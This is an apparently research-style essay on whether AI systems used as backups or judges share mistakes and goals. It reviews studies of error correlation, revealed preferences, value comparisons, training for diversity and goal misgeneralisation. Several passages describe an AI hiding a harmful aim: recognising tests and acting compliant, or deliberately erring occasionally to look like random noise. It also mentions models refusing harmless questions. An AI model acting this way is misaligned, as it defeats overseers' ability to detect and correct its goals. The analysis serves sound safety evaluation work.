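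The 87% figure should also be read with caution, because it isn't corrected for chance or for questions where one wrong option is especially tempting. Some questions were unfair. For example, all 15 models missed one that relied on a government resolution they hadn't been shown. Each model also answered each question only once, with one wording of the instructions. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models had overtaken by the time the results were published in October 2026.

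### Results from newer models

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that pick the better of two responses. With only two options, judges that are both wrong have made the same choice, so the correlation between their errors is enough to measure whether they make the same mistakes. On 400 pairs of responses, the three were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies made little difference. The mean correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

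The errors of these leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of much weaker models that anyone can download, partly because systems with such different error rates can't reach a correlation much above 0.5. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a low correlation is not a sufficient reason to add a weak system. The mixed vote scored 0.915, less than the 0.933 of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone, although on a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group did better, scoring 0.713 against 0.680.

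### Whether the results carry over to long tasks

Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures, because in a large group at least one model will usually guess right. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, both with and without answer options. Without options, 10 questions were missed by every model, but with options, none were.

Agents on long tasks also fail together. In *CWE-bench* (2026), agents had four attempts to repair each of 250 software security flaws. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon repaired 198, 197 and 193 of them, and all three failed on 24. If their failures had been independent, they would all have failed on only two or three. The published counts also imply that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both failed on 35 flaws, compared with 14 expected if their failures were independent, which is an error correlation of about 0.46. That is not far from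 the figure for judges, although some of the 24 shared failures may be due to faulty tasks.

Adding a second agent can still be worthwhile. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) compared ten models on 157 multi-step tasks. The best model completed 126. The other nine together completed 16 more, and a single well-chosen partner could add 11 of those. No model completed the remaining 15, which included all eight tasks that involved sitting down. Partners add less when tasks are very hard. In *LiveUIBench* (2026), 17 models failed 93% of their attempts at 500 tasks in everyday apps, and on most of the tasks, no model succeeded.

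These counts show which tasks the agents failed, but not whether they made the same mistake. Ron and colleagues came closer to finding this out by inspecting the code their agents wrote for the missile specification. Many programs calculated the circle through three points, but the task required the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes a different circle. Of 158 comparable pairs of programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority votes of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million.

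Errors are also harder to compare on longer tasks. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), one wrong step makes the next 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, so a tester who treats 200 steps as 200 separate cases will mostly be counting the consequences of one error. It makes more sense to count each task once and compare where and how each agent first went wrong. Tieman and Markou have not yet extended their method to records of agents' actions, which they call an important next test.

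The pattern also affects AI systems that check other systems' work. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), three AI judges assessed software repairs by 35 agents. Depending on the judge, the rate of wrongly accepting a failed repair was 38 to 48 percentage points higher when no other agent had solved the problem than when all the others had. Flawed reference answers may account for some of the gap. The rest means the judges were worst at catching failed repairs on the hardest problems, where the agents most needed checking.

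## Checking whether AI systems pursue the same goals

Tests for shared mistakes rely on cases with known right answers, which don't exist for goals. To compare two systems' goals, a tester has to get the systems to believe the same things and then see whether they still choose differently.

### Settling the facts

Suppose a chemical spill upstream may have reached the river, and three systems must each decide whether to close the water plant's intake. Closing it for nothing interrupts the supply, while leaving it open during a real spill contaminates the water. If a system treats a missed spill as F times as bad as a false alarm, it should close the intake when the probability p of a spill satisfies

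p × F > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/(1 + F)

| System | Badness of a missed spill (F) | Closes the intake above | Own estimate of p | Own decision | Decision if told p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10% | 5% | Leave open | Close |
| B | 2 | 33% | 25% | Leave open | Leave open |
| C | 9 | 10% | 15% | Close | Close |

Although A and B agree at first, A and C are the two with the same goals. A and C differ only in their estimates of the probability of a spill, while B cares much less about missing one. If the tester tells all three that the probability is 20%, A and C close the intake and B leaves it open. Testing only one probability can miss this difference, since all three would close the intake at 50% and leave it open at 5%. The tester should therefore try a range of probabilities and record where each system switches.

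In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the same reasoning to medical diagnosis. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, on problems such as heart disease and infant crying. Each model estimated the probability that a patient had the condition. Separately, it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then calculated which relative penalties for a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferral best explained the model's choices.

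The calculated costs matched between 61% and 82% of a model's decisions, so the models behaved to a fair degree as if they had goals. The costs the models stated when asked directly matched only 24% to 60% of their decisions. Part of that gap arises because the researchers fitted the calculated costs to those same decisions. Even so, asking a system how it weighs two kinds of error seems a poor way to find out.

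The experiment also exposed a problem with supplying the facts, because doing so changed the models' apparent goals as well as their beliefs. When Yamin and colleagues gave the models the true probability, they chose more decisively, as if they were more reluctant to defer. Giving a model its own earlier estimate had much the same effect, which suggests that the mere presence of a number was partly responsible. A tester could allow for this by asking each question twice, first with the system's own estimate and then with the true probability, so that both versions contain a number.

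A real decision also depends on more than one fact, so the tester has to settle both the state of the river and what will happen after each choice, such as whether a spill would disperse before reaching any customer.

### Repeating the choice

A disagreement that appears only once may be due to chance, so the tester should put the same choice to each system many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement. When one model answers one question repeatedly,

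error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the model's average answer to the right answer, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. The formula is a rearrangement of the ambiguity decomposition, using many answers from one system instead of one answer from each of several systems. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. The table gives three examples for a day when the right dose is 40.

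| Doses in ten runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 every time | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 20 five times, 60 five times | 0 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| 20 once, 40 nine times | 4 | 36 | 40 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a Chinese model family. The tasks included graduate-level science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on probabilities instead of distances.

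The clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among attempts at the same question, longer ones had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, though both were about equally accurate. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' mistakes were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, and that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance.

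Hägele and colleagues predict from this that when advanced AI systems work on complex tasks, their failures will tend to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They also found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but did not change the bias. Averaging ten answers from one dosing system to the same question would therefore make the result more stable without correcting a consistent error.

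*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the link between long reasoning and inconsistency but doubts that it reveals anything about the models. On many questions, a long argument may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, answers reached through long reasoning would be less consistent for any model.

### Consistent mistakes without a wrong goal

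A system can make consistent errors without pursuing a wrong objective, although Hägele and colleagues treat errors dominated by bias as the consistent pursuit of one. The dosing system with the silted probe reports 20 on every run, so its error is all bias, even though its goal is right. A misconception learned from training data can produce equally consistent errors, and models from different companies often give the same wrong answer.

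*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, another forum post, makes a similar objection to the imitation experiment. It argues that the small models had a large bias because they could not follow the path to the lowest point, and that nothing suggests they were aiming for a different point.

In replies to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their wording, especially in an accompanying blog post, was overstated, but they defended the main results. They also argued that their measure does cover a system that schemes against its developers, because such a system would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, so its errors would count as bias.

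This is right only if the system acts on its aim every time. The last row of the table could describe a system that deliberately underdoses the water on one run in ten, perhaps to avoid attention. Its error-incoherence is 0.9, so it would look like a system with a random fault. The shares of bias and variance in a system's errors therefore don't prove whether it has a harmful goal.

Another difficulty is that bias measures distance from the right answer, so it can be calculated only where people agree on what that answer is, while differences in goals matter most where they don't agree. For open-ended questions about safety, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers varied. They also note that bias can arise because a model misses the objective it was trained on or because that objective differs from what the developers intended. They think the second source was negligible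 in their tasks but worry that it could dominate where developers specify objectives badly. The dosing system rewarded for cutting costs would be an example.

Repetition is still a good first step, because it separates stable tendencies from chance. The tester can then supply the correct facts where a system is consistently wrong. Any error that remains may be due to a goal, although an error caused by an unlabelled unit would remain too.

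### Changing the stakes and the wording

The next step is to change the consequences of the choice, such as the price of coagulant. The plant's operators may want some sensitivity to price, so the useful comparison is how strongly each system responds.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured trade-offs by varying quantities. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, swapping the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first. They used the choices to calculate each outcome's *utility*, a number that is higher the more strongly the model favours the outcome. By varying the number of lives at stake, they estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny this preference when asked directly.

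The estimate depends on how GPT-4o understood the question, which asked what "state of the world" it would prefer. The question didn't specify that saving one group means letting the other die, so a model could reasonably think it was being asked which of two pieces of news is better. A tester should therefore ask again with both consequences spelled out. If the ratio changes much, the tester should be wary of calling it a goal.

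A system's choices can also be consistent without showing what its goal is. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) sets out tests of whether a model's choices are consistent with pursuing some objective, but notes that passing them doesn't restrict what that objective is. A system that always puts cost first could pass as easily as one that always puts safety first.

The priorities a model expresses also depend on the setting. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' priorities on an abstract questionnaire and in concrete dilemmas. In the dilemmas, the models generally gave less weight to abstract values concerned with whole systems and more to practical, personal ones. The questionnaire alone would therefore have given the wrong order of priorities for such decisions.

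### How similar the values of current models appear

Studies seem to conflict on whether existing models have the same values. Mazeika and colleagues calculated utilities for 500 outcomes in 23 models and found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They suggest that overlapping training data is the reason. However, the weaker models were also less consistent, and random inconsistency makes two sets of preferences look less alike, so some of the apparent convergence may be a reduction in noise.

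Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, reported even closer agreement. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, on subjects ranging from careers to family quarrels. Two language models wrote possible responses, each expressing one of the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, benevolence, achievement or power. Ten models, five American and five Chinese, repeatedly chose one response out of four. The correlation between the values favoured by any two models was between 0.99 and 1.00.

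The same ten models also filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. The values they reported had a mean correlation of only 0.32 with the values their choices expressed. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41. Rewording the instructions also changed the questionnaire results more than it changed the choices, which is another reason to rely on choices.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, appear to have found the opposite. They started from a list of 3,307 values and had AI models write requests in which two of those values conflict. One request asks for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve its costs, with no caveats. They gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, then scored each answer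 from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value.

Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 produced a significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced disagreement among most of the models. Anthropic's Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Google's Gemini emphasised emotional depth, and the OpenAI and xAI models favoured efficiency. Models from the same company were less consistent on some other values, including social equity and business effectiveness.

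### What averages hide

Much of the conflict between these results comes from what the researchers averaged. Huang and colleagues reduced each model to ten numbers, one for how often it chose each value across all the questions. Two systems can have identical totals and still disagree often. Suppose two dosing systems face the same 100 choices between safety and cost, and each chooses safety 70 times and cost 30 times. If they never choose cost in the same case, they disagree on 60 of the 100 cases, even though their value profiles are perfectly correlated.

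The human results show how little the ten numbers can distinguish. The average profile of the 47 participants correlated at 0.99 with that of the models, although correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. One possible reason is that responses expressing some values, such as benevolence, were better advice in most situations, so any sensible adviser would choose them more often.

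The contrast between uniform models and varied people is probably exaggerated too. Each person answered only about 107 scenarios. The researchers calculated that this is enough to estimate, to within 15 percentage points, how often someone chooses a value. Most of the models answered 75,000 queries, so chance affected the human profiles far more than the models' profiles.

The stress test has the opposite weakness, because its scenarios were designed to divide the models. In about two thirds of them, the person making the request was already biased towards one value. The share of scenarios that caused disagreement therefore doesn't show how often two models would disagree in ordinary work. The test does show that models with similar overall values can disagree sharply in particular cases. A designer choosing a backup system should compare the models' decisions case by case, on the trade-offs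 the system will face.

Some of those disagreements did not come from different goals. Claude Opus 4 refused many harmless biology questions that Claude Sonnet 4 answered, mainly because Anthropic had added a separate filter to Opus. Several larger models refused an ordinary programming request that involved "unsafe" code, a technical term in the language Rust, apparently because they mistook it for a security risk. Explaining the term would be an easy way to check whether these refusals came from a false belief.

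Other disagreements came from unclear instructions. OpenAI publishes a *model specification*, which describes how its models should behave and what they should value. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had three AI judges check the answers of five OpenAI models against it. All five answers failed the check in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. The rate was 0.7% in the least divisive scenarios and 9.7% in the most divisive.

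The study's summary reports that such failures are 5 to 13 times as common where models disagree, but this figure applies only to cases in which all five models failed at once. At least one model failed in 24% of the random scenarios and 82% of the divisive ones, a ratio of about 3.4. The judges agreed with one another only 68% to 77% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain.

In the divisive cases, the researchers found principles that contradict each other. For instance, under the specification, a model should assume that users have good intentions and also avoid helping with dangerous activities. Two systems built to follow the same document can resolve such a conflict differently. Systems can also depart from the document in the same way. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although Zhang, Sleight and colleagues think the specification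 required them to write it.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. It put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on the same ten-value scale as those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. It concludes that advanced models cluster tightly, mostly outside the range of human national groups.

By their figures, models within that cluster can still differ widely. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 is 0.536 from the human average and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505, so the two models must be at least 0.969 apart, nearly twice the average distance between humans (0.527). Successive versions of the same model also had different profiles, so testers should repeat the comparison after every update.

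Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that circumstances also changed the models' values. Pressure from social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and asking a model to reason before answering also changed its value profile. Two dosing systems that match under normal conditions could therefore diverge in an emergency, when the plant depends on them most.

### Systems that conceal their aims

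A questionnaire can fail to detect a hidden aim, because a system can give the answers its developers want whatever its actual goals are. This would not be difficult, since the system only has to recognise those answers. When Huang and colleagues told four models to pick the response that best expressed a particular value, the models succeeded 88.7% of the time on average.

The gap between professed and expressed values is not a sign of deceit, since people show a similar gap and a model may simply be inconsistent. Closing the gap would not prove honesty either, because a careful deceiver would make its choices in the test match its questionnaire answers.

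The other tests in this section fail in the same way if the system can recognise a test. System B could find out that the intake is supposed to be closed above 10% and close it at exactly that point whenever it suspects that someone is checking. It would do so on every repetition and under every wording, so its measured error would be zero and there would be no bias or variance to analyse. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that finding hidden goals remains a separate problem.

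Examining a model's internal activity does not necessarily reveal whether the model states its preferences truthfully. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple programs, called probes, to predict a model's preferences from this activity, and the probes worked better on larger models. But they trained the probes on the models' stated preferences, so if a model had answered falsely, its probe would have learned to predict the false answers.

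A concealed goal is easiest to detect in cases where acting on it would further it and the system has no sign that anyone is testing it. Requests for advice about family quarrels are unlikely to be such cases. If one of the ten models in Huang and colleagues' study had a concealed goal that the others lacked, its correlation with the other nine could still have been 0.99.

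## Making mistakes differ through data, architecture and training method

A developer who finds that two dosing systems make the same mistakes can change how one of them works without changing its goal. The easiest change is to reword its instructions, and the most drastic is to replace it with a different kind of program. The more of the training process the developer changes, the less the two systems' mistakes tend to overlap. But some changes take a lot of work and barely reduce the overlap, and others reduce it only by making a system worse.

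### A ranking from image recognition

The clearest ranking comes from image recognition, where researchers can train many models. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) paired ResNet-50, a standard model for labelling photographs, with other models of about the same accuracy (74% to 78%). For each pair, the researchers counted the photographs that only one model labelled correctly. Those counts, together with the models' accuracies, give the error correlations in the table. The last column shows how often each pair was right when the researchers averaged the two models' confidence in each label. ResNet-50 alone was right about 76% of the time.

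| What differs from the standard model | Error correlation | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting point only | 0.77 | 77.3% |
| Training settings | 0.70–0.77 | 76.7–77.5% |
| Architecture (the model's internal design) | 0.60–0.71 | 77.5–79.7% |
| Training objective, same photographs | 0.65–0.67 | 77.9–78.4% |
| Training data, often with the objective too | 0.37–0.65 | 79.7–83.4% |

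In the last row, the highest correlation, 0.65, belongs to a model trained on a larger set of photographs but in the usual way, from labels. The other three models learned by matching images with captions, which changes the objective as well as the data, and their correlations were 0.37 to 0.54. Changing the objective while keeping the same photographs gave about 0.65. So changing only the data or only the objective had little more effect than changing the architecture, but changing both had a large effect.

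The most different models also had different strengths. One caption-trained model was better at classifying man-made objects, while ResNet-50 was better at things found in nature. When only one of the two was right, it tended to be the more confident one, so averaging their confidence often produced the right label.

The first row is based on one retrained copy and the last on four models, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact figures. Language models may differ less than these image models did, because their developers all draw on much the same public internet.

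### Asking the same model again

The easiest way to get a different answer from a language model is to ask again, because the model chooses its words partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. A mistake caused by an unlucky choice of words may disappear on the second attempt, but a model that has learned something false about muddy rivers will probably give the same wrong dose each time. In Chen's tests, the errors in repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for six different models of similar accuracy.

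Asking one model the same question repeatedly can still be worth the extra computation. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), a study of models that choose the best of several responses, found that combining eight judgements from one model raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness. At higher temperatures the gain was as large as 9.8 percentage points. The method requires eight times as many answers, though a smaller model came within 2.3 points of the larger one when both were asked eight times.

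Adjusting the temperature further or varying the instructions seems to add little. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) found that changing the temperature rarely changed the consensus answer of a group of samples. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, giving each attempt a different prompt steadily lowered the score. The study attributes this to the attempts already being uncorrelated, which seems to contradict Chen's figure of 0.80.

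The two figures probably measure different things. The mathematics study counted right answers among attempts at the same problem, and one model's separate attempts at a given problem are independent by design. Chen compared errors across many questions, some of which the model gets wrong on nearly every attempt. Those attempts fail together because the questions are hard, so rewording the prompt helps only if it makes the hard questions easier.

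Sampling one model repeatedly is a weak safeguard where mistakes are dangerous. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), a majority vote of up to 20 answers from one model did not make its medical answers safe. Four groups of three models, each answering by vote, made fewer high-risk errors than the average of 34 single models. That average is easy to beat because it includes weak models that a hospital would not choose.

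### Retraining with a new random seed

A *random seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the model's starting values. Training again with a new seed produces a model that differs in detail from the first but may make similar mistakes. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to the next word. These probabilities became less alike early in training. They then became more alike again in larger models, but not in the smallest ones.

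Models with similar probabilities can still make different mistakes, but the trend is discouraging for anyone who wants a backup for a large model. Changing the base model's seed also means paying for its entire training again, so this is probably the least cost-effective option on the list.

### Different post-training on one base model

Changing only the post-training is far cheaper. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that even a new random seed at this stage can change individual answers on standard language tests. But post-training may leave the base model's false beliefs in place.

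The models that Kim and colleagues compared included two from Meta, Llama 3.1 70B and a larger version of Llama 3.2 that can also interpret images. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with an average of 60% across all pairs of models. Kim and colleagues note that this is consistent with Meta having built the second model on the first.

Buying models from different companies reduces shared errors less than this example suggests. On the same set of questions, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered much more, since two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often. Chen's error correlations were also only slightly higher within a company's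 family of models than between families (0.53 against 0.46 on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 against 0.38 on a harder set).

Spiro suggests that models from different companies resemble one another because they have overlapping training data, similar post-training based on human feedback, and similar architectures. These explanations are plausible, but Spiro did not test them separately.

### Different architecture and different data

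A model's architecture affects which patterns it learns easily, so changing the architecture can change the model's mistakes even when the data stay the same. On a second collection of models, Kim and colleagues found that a shared architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, from about 40%. This figure is less reliable than one from a controlled experiment because the models were finished products that also differed in other ways.

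Training models on different data is a more direct way to make their mistakes differ, because a model can't copy a false claim it has never seen. The second model needs separately collected data, since splitting one dataset between two models tends not to work for modern neural networks. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite earlier research in which a group of models trained on parts of a dataset did no better than one model trained on all of it.

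Collecting a separate dataset on that scale for a general language model would be very expensive. The approach is more promising for a narrow dosing system, because one version could learn from K-water's records and another from laboratory experiments, and each could use different sensors.

### Mixing models of unequal quality

The simplest way to get all these differences at once is to combine existing models from several developers. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) popularised one version, in which several models each propose an answer and another model, the *aggregator*, writes a final answer from the proposals. It reported consistently better results from using different models.

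Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, then gave the aggregator six answers from the best model alone. Another AI model judged the results against reference answers. The mixture of six models won 59.1% of the comparisons, and the six answers from one model won 65.7%. The models in the mixture varied widely in quality. When each answered alone, the best won 53.1% and the worst 25.4%.

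In a smaller test, Li and colleagues isolated the effect of adding a weaker model. They first combined 30 answers from one small model. Adding a second model of about the same accuracy improved the result by about 2 points, while adding one that was 5% less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

This fits Chen's finding that mixing models helps when they are similarly accurate. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, by a different Kim (2026), examined votes among 30 models and found that a majority vote of three models beat the best of the three in only 10% of the 4,060 possible trios. The rate rose to 19% when the best model was chosen on half of the questions and tested on the other half, which is closer to a real buyer's position.

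The audit also measured diversity as the share of questions that two models did not both answer correctly. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the models' average inaccuracy, so a designer who chose models to maximise it would mostly be choosing bad ones. After accounting for accuracy, voting still had a modest tendency to help less when the models failed on the same questions.

Even a successful mixture may owe little to variety. In a later experiment, Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, gave an aggregator 200 factual questions:

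| What the aggregator received | Accuracy with weaker models | Accuracy with stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| No proposed answers | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One proposed answer | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| The same answer three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three separate answers | 41.5% | 62.0% |

The weaker panel made the aggregator worse than it was alone. The stronger panel (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5) improved it by 15.5 points, but most of that gain came from reading just one good answer. Having three separate answers accounts for 3.3 to 6.7 points, depending on whether the comparison is with one answer repeated or one answer shown once. The stronger models were also allowed to reason for longer, so the experiment doesn't compare the models on equal terms.

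Adding a weaker model can still help if it is different enough. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to about 78% by adding a caption-trained model that was right only 63% of the time. They averaged the models' confidence, which gives an unsure model less influence than an equal vote would. But adding ResNet-50 to a model that was 90.2% accurate lowered accuracy to 89.0%. Testing the combination on cases with known answers is the safest course, and it can be inexpensive. Chen's published experiments covered up to 67 models and cost about $270.

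### Adding a different kind of method

A *symbolic checker* is a program that applies explicit rules instead of patterns learned from examples. At the water plant, it might reject any dose outside the range that laboratory tests support for the measured cloudiness. It can't absorb a false claim about rivers from the internet or make an unlucky choice of words. Its mistakes come from wrong rules, missing cases and bad inputs.

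This is a strong reason to expect low error correlation with a language model, but none of the experiments above measured it, so the checker's place at the top of the ranking is based on the mechanism. The protection would fail if the checker read the same silted probe as the dosing system, because the water would look clear and the checker would approve the dose of 20. It could also fail if a language model wrote the rules, because they may contain the misconception they are supposed to catch.

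Writing good rules takes expert time, and many tasks have no rules for deciding whether an answer is right. Where such rules exist, a checker also makes repeated attempts more valuable. Li and colleagues note that sampling a model many times can greatly raise its success rate on mathematics and code when a program can verify the answers. In every trio in Kim's audit, choosing the right answer whenever any member gave one would have beaten the best member. A reliable checker could do this, but a vote usually failed to.

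### Rewarding systems for being different

Instead of hoping that different training produces different mistakes, a developer can reward the difference itself. The best-known method is *negative correlation learning*. Training works by reducing a score called the *loss*, and this method subtracts something from the loss when a system's estimate is far from the group's average. Apart from a constant factor, the loss for each system, as given in *Stochastic Configuration Networks Ensemble for Large-Scale Data Analytics* (2017), is

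loss = (own estimate − right answer)² − λ × (own estimate − group average)²

The multiplier λ sets how much differences between the systems lower the loss. When λ is 0, each system trains independently. When λ is 1, the average loss equals the squared error of the group's average, by the ambiguity decomposition, so only the error of that average matters. The table shows the average loss for two dosing systems when the right dose is 40.

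| Two estimates | Average squared error | Loss, λ = 0.5 | Loss, λ = 1 | Loss, λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 and 39 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 39 and 41 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 30 and 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 | −20 |
| 10 and 70 | 900 | 450 | 0 | −180 |

With λ at 0.5, the loss gives the pair some credit for erring in opposite directions but still penalizes large errors heavily. At 1, estimates of 10 and 70 score better than two estimates of 39, because their average, 40, is exactly right. Above 1, the loss keeps falling as the estimates move apart, so training can increase both systems' errors without limit.

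According to *Amended Cross Entropy Cost* (2020), each training step corrects (1 − λ) times the system's own error plus λ times the group's error. If λ is 1.2 and the group's average already matches the correct answer of 40, a system that estimates 50 gets a correction of −0.2 times its own error, which pushes its estimate further from 40.

*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss has no lower limit when λ is above 1, for a wide class of loss functions that includes those for classification. An older upper limit on λ for M systems was M/(M − 1), which would allow a λ of 2 for a pair, but *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) also recommends keeping λ between 0 and 1.

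Even training models jointly on their combined error (λ = 1) did badly in practice. Jeffares and colleagues compared groups of image models trained this way with groups whose members trained separately, and separate training did better for all eight architectures. With five copies of one standard model, for example, accuracy was 68.1% with separate training and 62.7% with joint training.

They call the cause *learner collusion*, in which some members shift their estimates up and others down, so that the shifts cancel in training. In tests on numerical predictions, removing these constant shifts eliminated about half of the apparent diversity. The combined error also rose sharply when the researchers removed some members. That is a serious flaw in a backup, because if the system that reports 70 breaks down, the plant is left with the one that reports 10.

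Milder rewards for difference can also do harm. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 groups of image classifiers with varying rewards or penalties for difference. Encouraging difference improved 73% of the groups of small networks but worsened 61% of the groups of large ones. On a large set of photographs, accuracy fell from 71.5% with no reward to 70.2% with a strong one.

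Their explanation is that large networks are already right and confident about most images. Nobody can tell during training which future answers will be wrong, so the reward also increases disagreement on images the networks would have gotten right. Numerical estimates are less vulnerable because one system's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues found that large networks predicting numbers could benefit from the reward. A small λ might therefore help dosing systems that report numbers, if each still performs well alone.

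### When the change reaches the objective

Changing the sampling, random seed or architecture doesn't change the stated objective, because the developer still rewards the system for the right dose. New data doesn't change it either if the developer keeps the same reward, although any retraining might change a system's goals by accident. Negative correlation learning and a different reward in post-training, however, deliberately change what training favours.

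It is hard for a developer to make AI systems' mistakes very different without also changing their goals. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues observe that their most distinctive models were trained on objectives that did not directly maximise labelling accuracy. This is fairly harmless in an image classifier, which only produces labels that researchers can check. But when a system chooses actions, its training objective also shapes what it tries to bring about.

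Such a change can look like a success if error correlation is the only measure. Suppose a developer gives the second dosing system an extra reward for saving coagulant. The first system still makes its mistakes when the river is muddy, while the second now underdoses when coagulant is expensive. Their wrong doses fall on different days, so the measured correlation drops and the second system looks like a better backup. But it now underdoses because it is rewarded for saving coagulant, not because it misjudges the river.

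A system trained with λ above 1 could have a similar problem. Even if it correctly calculates that the river needs 40, its training has rewarded it for reporting something else whenever the other system reports 40.

A developer who changes an objective or reward should therefore test the system's goals again before counting the lower correlation between errors as protection. If the second system knows the correct facts about the river but still gives a lower dose when coagulant is expensive, the developer has probably changed its goal as well as its mistakes. If the system was rewarded for differing from the other system, the test should also vary the other system's answer.

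## How training for different mistakes can change goals

A system's goal can change even if the developer keeps its reward the same, because the same training data can fit several goals. Suppose a dosing system learns from records in which the water was safe whenever the meter at the plant's outlet read clear. One copy might aim for safe water and another for a clear reading, and both would score perfectly on the records. If the outlet meter later sticks at "clear", the second copy has no reason to add coagulant, even if it is told that the meter is broken.

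Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its developer trained it for.

### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The program controlling the character earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run right, so when the researchers moved the coin to random places, it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles.

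A program that ignores coins still collects many of them, because some lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, found that a program trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of levels. This was barely more than the 55.50% for a baseline program, which showed how often a program gets the coin by accident.

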